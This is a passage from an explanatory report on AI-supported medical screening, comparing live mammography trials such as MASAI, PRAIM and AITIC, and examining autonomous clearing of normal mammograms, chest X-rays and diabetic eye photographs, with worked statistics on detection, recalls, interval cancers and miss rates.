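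Frequent changes to the threshold are also risky. A service that screens 500 women a week sees 1,000 in two weeks, and in that time a true flag rate of 5% could easily appear as anything from 3.7% to 6.3%. A gap as large as the ones in London justifies a quick change, but someone who adjusted the threshold for every one-point difference would mostly be reacting to chance. The service also needs to record the date of each change and the scanners affected, because the interval cancers used to evaluate it may not appear for another three years.

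## Live mammography trials in which a person reads every exam

Researchers who simulate screening on old mammograms have to guess how people will respond to a model's flags. In the early 2020s, programmes in Sweden, Denmark, Germany, Scotland and the United States instead let a model influence real screening, while at least one person still read every mammogram. Each programme found between 4% and 29% more cancers. Only the Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random and has reported interval cancers, so its results deserve the most weight.

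### One reader for most women, two for the highest scores

MASAI recruited women at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 16 radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the images. Software assigned each woman at random to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, an AI product called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images without them. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

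The full results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
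| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Human reads, including consensus | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (plausible range 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer reads and only seven more false alarms. The reduction in reads is also more robust than those from simulations that use a model as second reader, because the number of consensus meetings hardly rose. The totals imply that the team counted each meeting as two reads. Counting it as five would still leave a 42% reduction.

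*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the scores of the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The product gave no score to 306 of them.

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
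| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The second reader therefore spent time on the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. But the table leaves out cancers that a single reader missed, and these may well have had low scores. In earlier studies that ran the same version of the product on old records, only 45% of interval cancers scored 10.

The 29% increase in cancers detected presumably came from showing radiologists the model's scores and marks, since removing a second reader can't by itself reveal more cancers. A programme that copied the sorting rule but hid the marks would have little reason to expect the same gain. The radiologists also did not simply follow the model. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of those women.

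The vendor had calibrated the product to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% received one. If a tenth had, the number of reads would have fallen by about 43%, and more women would have had two readers.

### Interval cancers: no more, but not shown to be fewer

MASAI's main purpose was to compare interval cancers, which the team counted for up to two years after screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group. Gommers and colleagues give the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

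The trial showed that AI-supported reading is unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 18%, which is within the trial's margin. It did not show that AI-supported reading lowers the rate. The AI group had 2 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range equivalent to 7 fewer to 3 more.

Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study was not large enough to show superiority (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Many reports nevertheless described a 12% reduction, and Lund University promised fewer missed cancers in its headline. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

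The interval cancers in the AI group also appeared less dangerous. Fewer were larger than 2 cm (38 versus 48), and fewer were of subtypes with a poorer prognosis (43 versus 59). However, chance could explain both differences. Even the second result is compatible with anything from half as many such cancers in the AI group to 8% more.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in sensitivity is larger than chance would usually produce, but as in the earlier example, AI may have raised its sensitivity partly by finding extra cancers that would otherwise have appeared later or never. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group, although two random groups of this size should have about the same number. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, still including 82 interval cancers,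 its sensitivity would have been 77%.

The extra cancers included both less and more aggressive types. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But there were also ten more triple-negative cancers, which tend to grow fast, and of the 21 extra cases of DCIS, 12 were high-grade and none were low-grade. The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were ones found early, because those ought to be missing from the AI group's later results.

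MASAI's main weakness is its narrow setting. It used one reading unit, one make of scanner, one AI product and one screening round, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Sweden also screens women more often than Britain does, every 18 months to two years rather than every three years, so a cancer missed by a single reader in Britain would have longer to grow.

### Routine use in Denmark and a paired study in Stockholm

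The Capital Region of Denmark uses a similar rule in its routine screening programme. One radiologist reads the examinations that the model rates as likely normal, and two read the rest with its help. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women after the change, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Recalls fell by 20.5%, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and the reading workload fell by 33.5%.

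Because this comparison is between two periods, anything else that changed between them may have contributed. Pandemic delays, for instance, could have raised the cancer rate. But a higher cancer rate would normally bring more recalls, and recalls fell by a fifth, so the radiologists' reading probably did change. The comparison covers only what screening found, so it can't show whether interval cancers also changed.

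In ScreenTrustCAD, led by researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, two radiologists and a model each read the mammograms of all 55,581 women without seeing the others' opinions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the model could send a woman to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged her. Radiologists at the conference therefore judged the cases that only the model had flagged.

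The researchers then worked out which cancers each pair of readers would have brought to the conference. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a range from no change to 9% more. The radiologist and model would also have recalled 4% fewer women. The model alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

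The study did not reduce the reading workload, because every woman's exam received all three reads. A conference held after two reads might also reach different decisions from one held after three. The hospital replaced one of its radiologists with the model in mid-2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). A follow-up analysis compares the new arrangement with nine months in 2018 and 2019, but so much changed in between that this comparison can add only modest support to the paired result.

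### From 3,959 alerts to 204 cancers

In the German study PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram, so any saving had to come from faster reading. The model used the two cut-offs that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. In a special viewer, it tagged low-scoring exams as normal and provided a safety net for high-scoring ones through alerts that marked the suspicious area.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives the outcome of this safety net at each step.

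| Step | Women | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 | |
| The score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist cleared the examination and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 | 48% |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

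Most of the alerts that never appeared were presumably for women the radiologist had already flagged. When an alert did appear, radiologists rejected it slightly more often than they accepted it, and the consensus conference dismissed half of the cases in which they accepted it. These two checks explain why the alerts led to so few false alarms. About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

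The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group, and 142 of them were invasive. The PRAIM researchers write that screening would otherwise have missed all 204. That number may be a little too high, because each alert followed one radiologist's decision and the other radiologist might have flagged the same woman. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. The researchers plan to examine those cases after two to three years of follow-up.

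Radiologists also corrected the model, finding 20 cancers among examinations it had tagged as normal, though they recalled 1,905 women to find them. Such cancers could be missed under any plan to leave these examinations unread, as in PRAIM's own automation scenario and the Spanish AITIC trial.

### Correcting for the radiologists' choices

PRAIM was not randomised. Its 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had made their notes in the same program.

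This habit left too many suspicious examinations in the control group, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. The researchers changed their analysis plan to use overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its readers would use the AI viewer, given who the readers were and whether the model had tagged the examination as normal. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by its probability of being in the control group, and vice versa.

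Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 examinations tagged normal and 1,000 others, and uses the AI viewer for 90% of those tagged normal and 30% of the others.

| | AI group | Control group | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 900 | 100 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| Not tagged normal | 300 | 700 | 300 × 0.7 = 210 | 700 × 0.3 = 210 |

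Before weighting, three-quarters of the AI group but an eighth of the control group had the normal tag. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix. The method also gives little weight to radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI viewer, since they offer no fair comparison.

The correction made a large difference.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
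| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (range 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. In the raw figures, the AI group had 16% more recalls, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends entirely on the weighting.

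Weighting can only balance what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist noticed something worrying and then switched software, neither the normal tag nor the reader's identity would reveal it. Such switching would make AI look worse on detection and better on recalls, so the detection result is probably safer than the recall result. The team also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. The difference was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the range of −9.9% to +11.6% could not rule out a moderate bias.

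The benefit of finding the extra cancers was also less certain in PRAIM than in MASAI. More than half of the gain was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. But PRAIM covered 12 sites and five makes of scanner and excluded no radiologists for inexperience, so it is better evidence than MASAI that a gain is possible outside a single expert unit.

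### Extra reviews in Aberdeen and the United States

GEMINI, the Scottish study of 10,889 women, had a live part and a simulated part, and its headline result combines them. In the live part, two people read each mammogram as usual, and senior readers then reviewed 1,345 examinations that only the model had flagged. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, seven of them invasive, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Each extra cancer took about 122 reviews and five recalls. In four of the 11 cases, readers had already cleared the woman at routine arbitration before the model's flag led to another review.

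In the simulated part, de Vries and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the model had replaced the second reader whenever both the model and the first reader cleared a woman. The primary workflow combines this calculation with the live reviews. The figures for reads assume that one person reviews each extra flag.

| Change from routine double reading | Live extra reviews | Simulated replacement of second reads | Both together |
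|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +10.4% | No change | +10.4% |
| Recalls | +11.3% | −12.2% | −0.8% |
| Human reads | +6% | −37% | −31% |

The 11 cancers are an observed result, but with so few, the true gain could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. The saving in reads and the stable recall rate depend on the simulation. The simulation removes about 60 recalls of healthy women whom only the second reader had flagged, which offsets the 55 recalls that the live reviews added. If first readers knew that the model might be the only other reader, they might flag more women, which would reduce that benefit.

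American programmes use only one reader, so a model cannot replace a second read and can only direct extra effort to selected cases. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied such an arrangement at 109 outpatient sites in four states. A radiologist first read each exam with the model's marks and suspicion rating. If the radiologist cleared a woman whose score was above a threshold, a breast specialist also reviewed the exam. If the specialist also found it suspicious, the two doctors discussed the case and the first radiologist made the decision.

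The specialists reviewed 8.0% of examinations. Louis and colleagues compared 208,891 examinations read this way with 370,692 from before the change. Detection rose 21.6%, from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. For every 10,000 women, that is about 10 more cancers found and 50 more women recalled. MASAI found 76 extra cancers with only seven additional false alarms, so the American gain came with far more false alarms per extra cancer.

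Detection rose by 20% to 23% in each of the racial and breast-density groups compared, which is encouraging because European trials have seldom recorded race. Recalls rose most among Hispanic women, by 9.2%. The design is weaker than the study's size suggests, because the study compares two periods, has no data on interval cancers or tumour stage, and can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the specialist's review. After the team adjusted for age, race, breast density and the individual radiologist, the gain was 1.3 cancers per 1,000, with a range from 0.35 to 2.2. All nine authors work for or advise DeepHealth, which makes the product.

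### Larger trials and the evidence so far

When MASAI's final results appeared in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Two larger trials are meant to follow. EDITH, which the UK government announced in February 2025, plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether one reader with AI can do the work of two. PRISM, led by two University of California campuses, randomly assigns American mammograms to a radiologist working with or without AI. Because it tests whether AI improves a single reader's decisions, it will provide little evidence about reducing the number of reads.

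EDITH may be large enough to answer the question that MASAI left open. In the running example, 30 of 10,000 British women develop an interval cancer over three years. A trial would need about 340,000 women in each group to detect a 12% fall from that rate. EDITH's groups would be close to that size if it enrolls as many women as planned and divides them evenly. A full count of interval cancers would not be available until three years after the last woman's screen.

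Until then, the evidence for programmes with double reading is strongest for MASAI's rule, provided that they adopt the scores and marks along with the sorting. A programme whose main aim is to find more cancers could add a safety net to its existing reading, as PRAIM and GEMINI did, though this saves no reads by itself. The percentages below compare each arrangement with the reading it replaced, which was single reading in the United States and double reading elsewhere.

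| Study | Comparison | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Random groups | +29% | +8%, could be chance | −44% | One reading unit, one screening round |
| Capital Region, Denmark | Before and after | +17% | −20.5% | −33.5% | Other changes between the periods |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Same women | +4% | −4% | One of two first reads removed, by calculation | All women had three reads |
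| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | +18% | −2.5%, could be chance | No change | Results depend on statistical correction |
| GEMINI, Scotland, live part | Same women | +10% | +11% | +6% | Only 11 extra cancers |
| GEMINI, Scotland, combined | Same women, partly simulated | +10% | −1% | −19% to −31% | No one read with the full system |
| United States, four states | Before and after | +22% | +6% | +8% | Two changes at once, no interval cancers |

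## Letting AI clear normal exams alone: mammograms, chest X-rays and eye photographs

MASAI, PRAIM and the other live trials kept at least one person reading every mammogram. Autonomous rule-out gives up that safeguard. In the main mammography and chest X-ray studies, clinicians still read every examination so that researchers could count the disease a model would wrongly clear. The results are therefore estimates of what would happen if no one read the cleared examinations. In diabetic eye screening, however, American clinics have been allowed since 2018 to give patients a result from a photograph that no clinician has interpreted.

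### Eleven cancers among 19,917 cleared examinations

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes the AITIC trial, which ran in the routine screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara, the product used in MASAI, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

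Because the design was paired, two radiologists still read the examinations that the model cleared, as part of the standard strategy. If they found a cancer, it counted as a miss for the AI strategy, but the woman did not have to wait for symptoms. The results are from OncoDaily's article of the same title.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
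| Human reads | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut human reads by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (plausible range 6.6% to 24.4%). It also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). The trial allowed a relative rise of only 5%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recall, although Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed. The published percentages imply about 190 extra false alarms for the 30 extra cancers found.

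The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The standard strategy missed 54 of these and the AI strategy missed 24. Of those 24, the model had cleared 11, and radiologists had missed the other 13 even with the model's help. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it, but the fair comparison is 24 to 54 because the AI strategy also includes the radiologists' readings.

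Clearing an examination can't find a cancer, so the whole gain in detection came from the model's help with the examinations that people still read. A programme could use that help and still have two unaided readers check the low-scoring examinations, which would have found 239 cancers in Córdoba. Leaving the low-scoring examinations unread missed 11 of those cancers, or about 5%, and saved 39,834 reads, about 3,600 for each cancer missed. The standard strategy as a whole took 316 reads for each cancer found.

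MASAI's rule is a compromise, because one radiologist still reads the low-scoring examinations. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of the cleared cases, which must mean 10 of the 11. A single reader would have found about six of the cancers, half of those ten plus the one that both readers saw. Keeping that reader would have cut the saving in reads from 64% to 32%. Finding each of the six cancers would have taken about 3,300 reads, or 28 to 55 hours of work at the 30 to 60 seconds per read reported from Aberdeen.

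The model cleared cancers more often in tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) than in ordinary mammograms. Tomosynthesis accounted for nine of the 11 cleared cancers but fewer than half of the cleared examinations. The model cleared roughly one cancer per 1,000 low-scoring tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 low-scoring ordinary mammograms. The second figure is based on only two cancers, but it is close to the rate in MASAI, where a single reader found one cancer per 5,100 examinations with the same scores. The AI strategy also did not clearly increase the number of cancers found with tomosynthesis, so a unit that uses tomosynthesis has less to gain from the strategy and more to lose by leaving examinations unread.

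None of these counts include cancers that the model and both standard readers missed. For those women, rule-out would only have removed the chance that a better reader, or one of the same readers on a better day, would find the cancer.

### PRAIM's normal examinations, had nobody read them

In PRAIM, the German study, the model tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists still read them all. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also estimates what would have happened if radiologists had not read the tagged examinations. The researchers counted every tagged examination in the AI group as cleared and removed any recall or cancer diagnosis that had followed from a radiologist's reading of it.

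| Change from control group | Radiologists read everything | Tagged examinations unread (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Recalls | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Consensus conferences | +1.4% | −19.4% |

Detection hardly changed because radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations. As in AITIC, the gain came from the examinations that people still read.

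The figure of 20 may be too low. Radiologists in the AI group could see the "normal" tag, which might have made them less suspicious. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the model would have tagged, almost twice the rate in the AI group. Chance and the radiologists' choice of viewer may each explain part of the difference. Even at the higher rate, people would have to read about 4,300 tagged examinations to find one cancer.

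Letting AI clear normal examinations alone would also reduce reading time by less than it reduces the number of reads, because normal examinations are quicker to read. Radiologists using the AI viewer took 39 seconds on average for a tagged examination and 67 seconds for any other. In the AI group, tagged examinations therefore accounted for 59% of examinations but only about 46% of reading time.

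On 2 September 2026, Vara, whose product was tested in PRAIM, announced a European certificate that lets the product report clearly normal mammograms on its own (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*). It was the first such certificate in breast screening, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. Vara also runs a monitoring system that sets each site's threshold, tracks scanner changes and returns the site to full reading if the site's figures move outside fixed limits.

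A certificate permits this use but does not show how well it works. The Next Web points out that PRAIM, the study Vara cites as its foundation, tested AI-supported double reading. National guidelines still determine whether a programme may leave examinations unread, and Vara did not expect an immediate switch. Transpara, the product used in AITIC, has no equivalent permission; ScreenPoint Medical says the product's current European certificate and American clearance do not cover autonomous use.

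### What counts as a normal chest X-ray

A screening mammogram is mainly used to check whether a woman may have breast cancer. A chest X-ray can show a tumour, an infection, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and the patient may already be ill. The share of X-rays a model can clear therefore depends on who is having them and what the hospital counts as normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), a rapid evidence review, puts the share showing disease at 1% to 20% in preventive examinations. The share was far higher in Danish hospitals.

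In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested a product on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four of those hospitals. AuntMinnie identifies the product as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including those with only unremarkable findings. The model cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which was 7.8% of all 1,529. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding.

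The model's sensitivity for any abnormality was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports. That comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who may have seen minor findings but judged them not worth reporting. For critical findings, which are harder to justify leaving out, sensitivity was 99.8% for the model and 93.5% for the reports.

Rule-out would not necessarily have caught the 39 critical findings absent from the reports, because a model used only for rule-out passes the X-rays it doesn't clear to the same radiologists who missed those findings. The model and radiologists together could catch more than radiologists alone only if the model also pointed out abnormalities, or if radiologists used the time they saved to read more carefully.

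Plesner's group next looked for a suitable threshold, using 1,961 X-rays. This time they counted X-rays with only minor, expected findings as unremarkable, along with normal ones, which brought the unremarkable share to 37%. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the model could correctly clear 24.5% to 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while keeping its sensitivity at 98% or more. At the upper end, more than 20% of all X-rays could have gone unread, with fewer critical misses than in the original reports.

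The researchers also set the threshold so that the model missed as many abnormal X-rays as the reports had, 158 of 1,231. A chest radiologist, who didn't know whether the model or the report had made each miss, graded the model's misses as more serious on average. Plesner suggests this is because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's illness and the model does not. A hospital that sets a model to match its radiologists' sensitivity would therefore probably make care worse, so the model's sensitivity needs to be higher than theirs.

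### British tests on a larger scale

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing rule-out in practice. Hospitals in Somerset and in Calderdale and Huddersfield had been using a product called red dot on X-rays requested by family doctors. It issued a report for each X-ray it classified as normal with high confidence, on average within about seven seconds. A radiologist then audited every cleared X-ray, 99.3% of them within 24 hours, so the X-rays went unread by a radiologist only temporarily.

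Over six weeks, the model cleared 930 of 4,654 X-rays, and the auditors disagreed with 36 of those decisions. Ten involved long-standing bone changes or harmless variations, and nine involved images too poor to judge. With a definition of normal closer to the one doctors use in practice, the number of disagreements fell to 22. The auditors considered none of the 36 clinically significant, but with only 930 cleared X-rays, the true rate of significant misses could plausibly be as high as 3 per 1,000. All five authors worked for Behold.ai, which makes the product. They adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that each site cleared 20%.

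AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger audit that compared ChestLink with existing reports on 82,761 British X-rays. Clinicians had called 37,048 of them normal, and the model cleared 9,821 with high confidence. The model cleared 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant. Software sorted the written reports into normal and abnormal, so some of the 426 may be sorting errors.

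*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest prospective test, a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. A model from the company Annalise scored 63,083 X-rays and cleared 12,422 of them. Expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among the cleared X-rays.

| Study | X-rays cleared | Disagreements among them | Serious ones | Who read the cleared X-rays |
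|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 130 of 1,529 (8.5%) | 10 (7.7%) | 1 | Radiologists, before the test |
| Smith and colleagues | 930 of 4,654 (20%) | 36 (3.9%) | 0 | Auditors, usually within a day |
| ChestLink audit, from AuntMinnie | About 9,800 of 82,761 (12%) | 426 (4.3%) | 15 | Clinicians, before the test |
| Storey and colleagues | 12,422 of 63,083 (20%) | About 750 (6%) | 31 | Radiologists, as usual |

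The studies define a serious miss differently, so the fourth column is only a rough comparison. The two large British studies had 1.5 and 2.5 serious misses per 1,000 cleared X-rays. Both rates are probably too low, because the experts reviewed only cases where the model and the report disagreed. If both had missed a tumour, the experts would not have seen the X-ray.

### An NPV of 94% and a miss rate of 0.05%

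Storey and colleagues report a negative predictive value (NPV) of 94% and a miss rate of 0.05% for the same 12,422 cleared X-rays. The NPV looks much worse because the two figures count different errors and divide by different totals.

The negative predictive value (NPV) counts as an error every cleared X-ray that the radiologist's report had called abnormal, however trivial the finding. The model and the report agreed that about 11,670 X-rays, 18.5% of the total, were normal. The model also cleared about 750 X-rays whose reports were labelled abnormal. The researchers found that the software used to label the reports had mislabelled 412. If all 412 were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remain. Experts judged 31 of these clinically significant.

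| What counts as an error | Number | Share of the 12,422 cleared | Share of all 63,083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement with the report | About 750 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Disagreements left after removing labelling errors | About 340 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Clinically significant misses | 31 | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The NPV of 94% comes from the top row and the miss rate from the bottom right-hand corner. Dividing the misses by all X-rays makes the result look five times better than dividing by the cleared ones, because the total includes 50,661 X-rays that the model passed on and so could not wrongly clear. For a patient whose X-ray goes unread, the chance of a miss is 0.25%, or one in 400. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year could expect about 49 misses.

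Neither figure measures the share of serious disease that the model cleared. To calculate it, a hospital would also need to know how many of the X-rays passed on to radiologists had clinically significant findings.

The model cleared a fifth of X-rays, but its specificity was only 35%, so it flagged nearly two-thirds of normal X-rays as abnormal and left them for radiologists to read. According to the reports, 43% of the X-rays it flagged were normal. A radiologist who took each flag as a sign of disease might order unnecessary scans.

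Sectra, the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, says in *Oxipit* that ChestLink has had a European certificate for autonomous use since 2022. Oxipit says the model could clear 15% to 40% of X-rays, and that installation starts with an analysis of the hospital's past X-rays to estimate the share there. The share was 8.5% in the Danish test and about 12% in the British one. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* (2022) describes a further check at each site before the model runs alone, and a plan to begin autonomous use the following year. Plesner and the British researchers do not report results from patients whose X-rays nobody read, so the safety of leaving X-rays unread remains an estimate. Doing so is not currently legal in the UK, because a person must sign each report.

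### Eye photographs and the images a model can't grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness and often has no early symptoms, so people with diabetes have their retinas photographed regularly. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which analyses these photographs in primary care without a clinician interpreting them. The Next Web describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

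Eye screening suits this arrangement better than chest radiology because the device screens for only one disease and family doctors' surgeries rarely have anyone who can read the photographs. The device makes a test available to patients who would otherwise have to visit an eye specialist and might not go. In programmes where trained graders already read every photograph, it would remove a human check, and the comparison would be closer to AITIC's.

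How a study counts photographs that are too dark or blurred to grade can greatly change its results. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people, 100 of whom need treatment. The device can't grade the photographs of 100 people, including 20 who need treatment. It correctly flags 72 of the other 80 who need treatment, so the manufacturer could report a sensitivity of 90% by leaving out the ungradable photographs.

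| What happens after an ungradable photograph | People needing treatment who are referred | Healthy people referred because of a poor image |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic refers the patient to a specialist | 92 of 100 | 80 |
| The clinic waits until the next routine screen | 72 of 100 | 0 |

A hospital should ask for sensitivity among everyone whose eyes were photographed, and for the share of ungradable images in clinics like its own. Staff can retake a poor photograph while the patient is still there, perhaps with drops to widen the pupil, which should reduce needless referrals. They should never record an ungradable photograph as normal. Mammography products can't process every examination either, but the two usual readers are available to read the rest.

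### Is the last reader worth keeping?

The argument for leaving cleared examinations unread is strongest where people find very little in them. In Córdoba, two people would have to read about 1,800 low-scoring examinations to find one cancer, and the German radiologists recalled 95 women for every cancer they found among examinations tagged as normal. Leaving these examinations unread would spare many healthy women a worrying recall. Reading long runs of normal images might also make people less alert to abnormal ones.

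Delay is another reason to let AI clear normal exams alone. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) estimate that 330,000 British X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Without an immediate report from a model, these patients would realistically wait several weeks for one from a radiologist. Nash and colleagues hope that clearing normal X-rays would also speed up diagnosis for patients with cancer.

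A British randomised trial gives reason to doubt that. LungIMPACT included 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts and switched AI prioritisation on or off by day. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. Only 477 scans met the national standard of 72 hours, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. LungIMPACT changed the order of reading and left no X-ray unread, but the wait for CT would also limit the benefit of rule-out, because freeing radiologists' time helps patients with suspected cancer only if the hospital can scan them sooner.

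One reason to keep a human as the last reader is that a model may miss conditions it was not built to find. A device that grades diabetic retinopathy may miss signs of glaucoma that a person might notice in the same photograph. In mammography, some cancers look harmless, and a reader notices them only because they are new. Models mostly miss these cancers and also perform poorly in women who have had breast-conserving treatment for an earlier cancer, according to the website DenseBreast-info. A programme can reduce this last risk by never letting the model clear women with a history of breast cancer.

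Rare findings are harder to guard against because even large studies contain few of them. Suppose a dangerous condition appears in one chest X-ray in 20,000. Storey's trial would have included about three cases. Clearing all three would have added only three serious misses, and the miss rate would still have been about 0.05%. A radiologist could miss the same cases, but different radiologists tend to make different mistakes, while one model may make the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

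A patient can be ill even when the image is normal. Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one, but a model that sees only the image can't, which leaves the responsibility entirely with the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Under the workflow Nash and colleagues propose, that doctor could still ask a radiologist to review any cleared X-ray.

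Once people stop reading cleared examinations, a hospital also loses its easiest way of noticing that the model has got worse. The screening service described earlier sees 500 women a week and finds about 208 cancers a year. A 5% loss, as in Córdoba, would mean finding ten fewer cancers a year, but chance could move the total by nearly 30 in either direction. Monitoring the detection rate, as Vara's system does, could therefore reveal a serious breakdown but not a loss this small.

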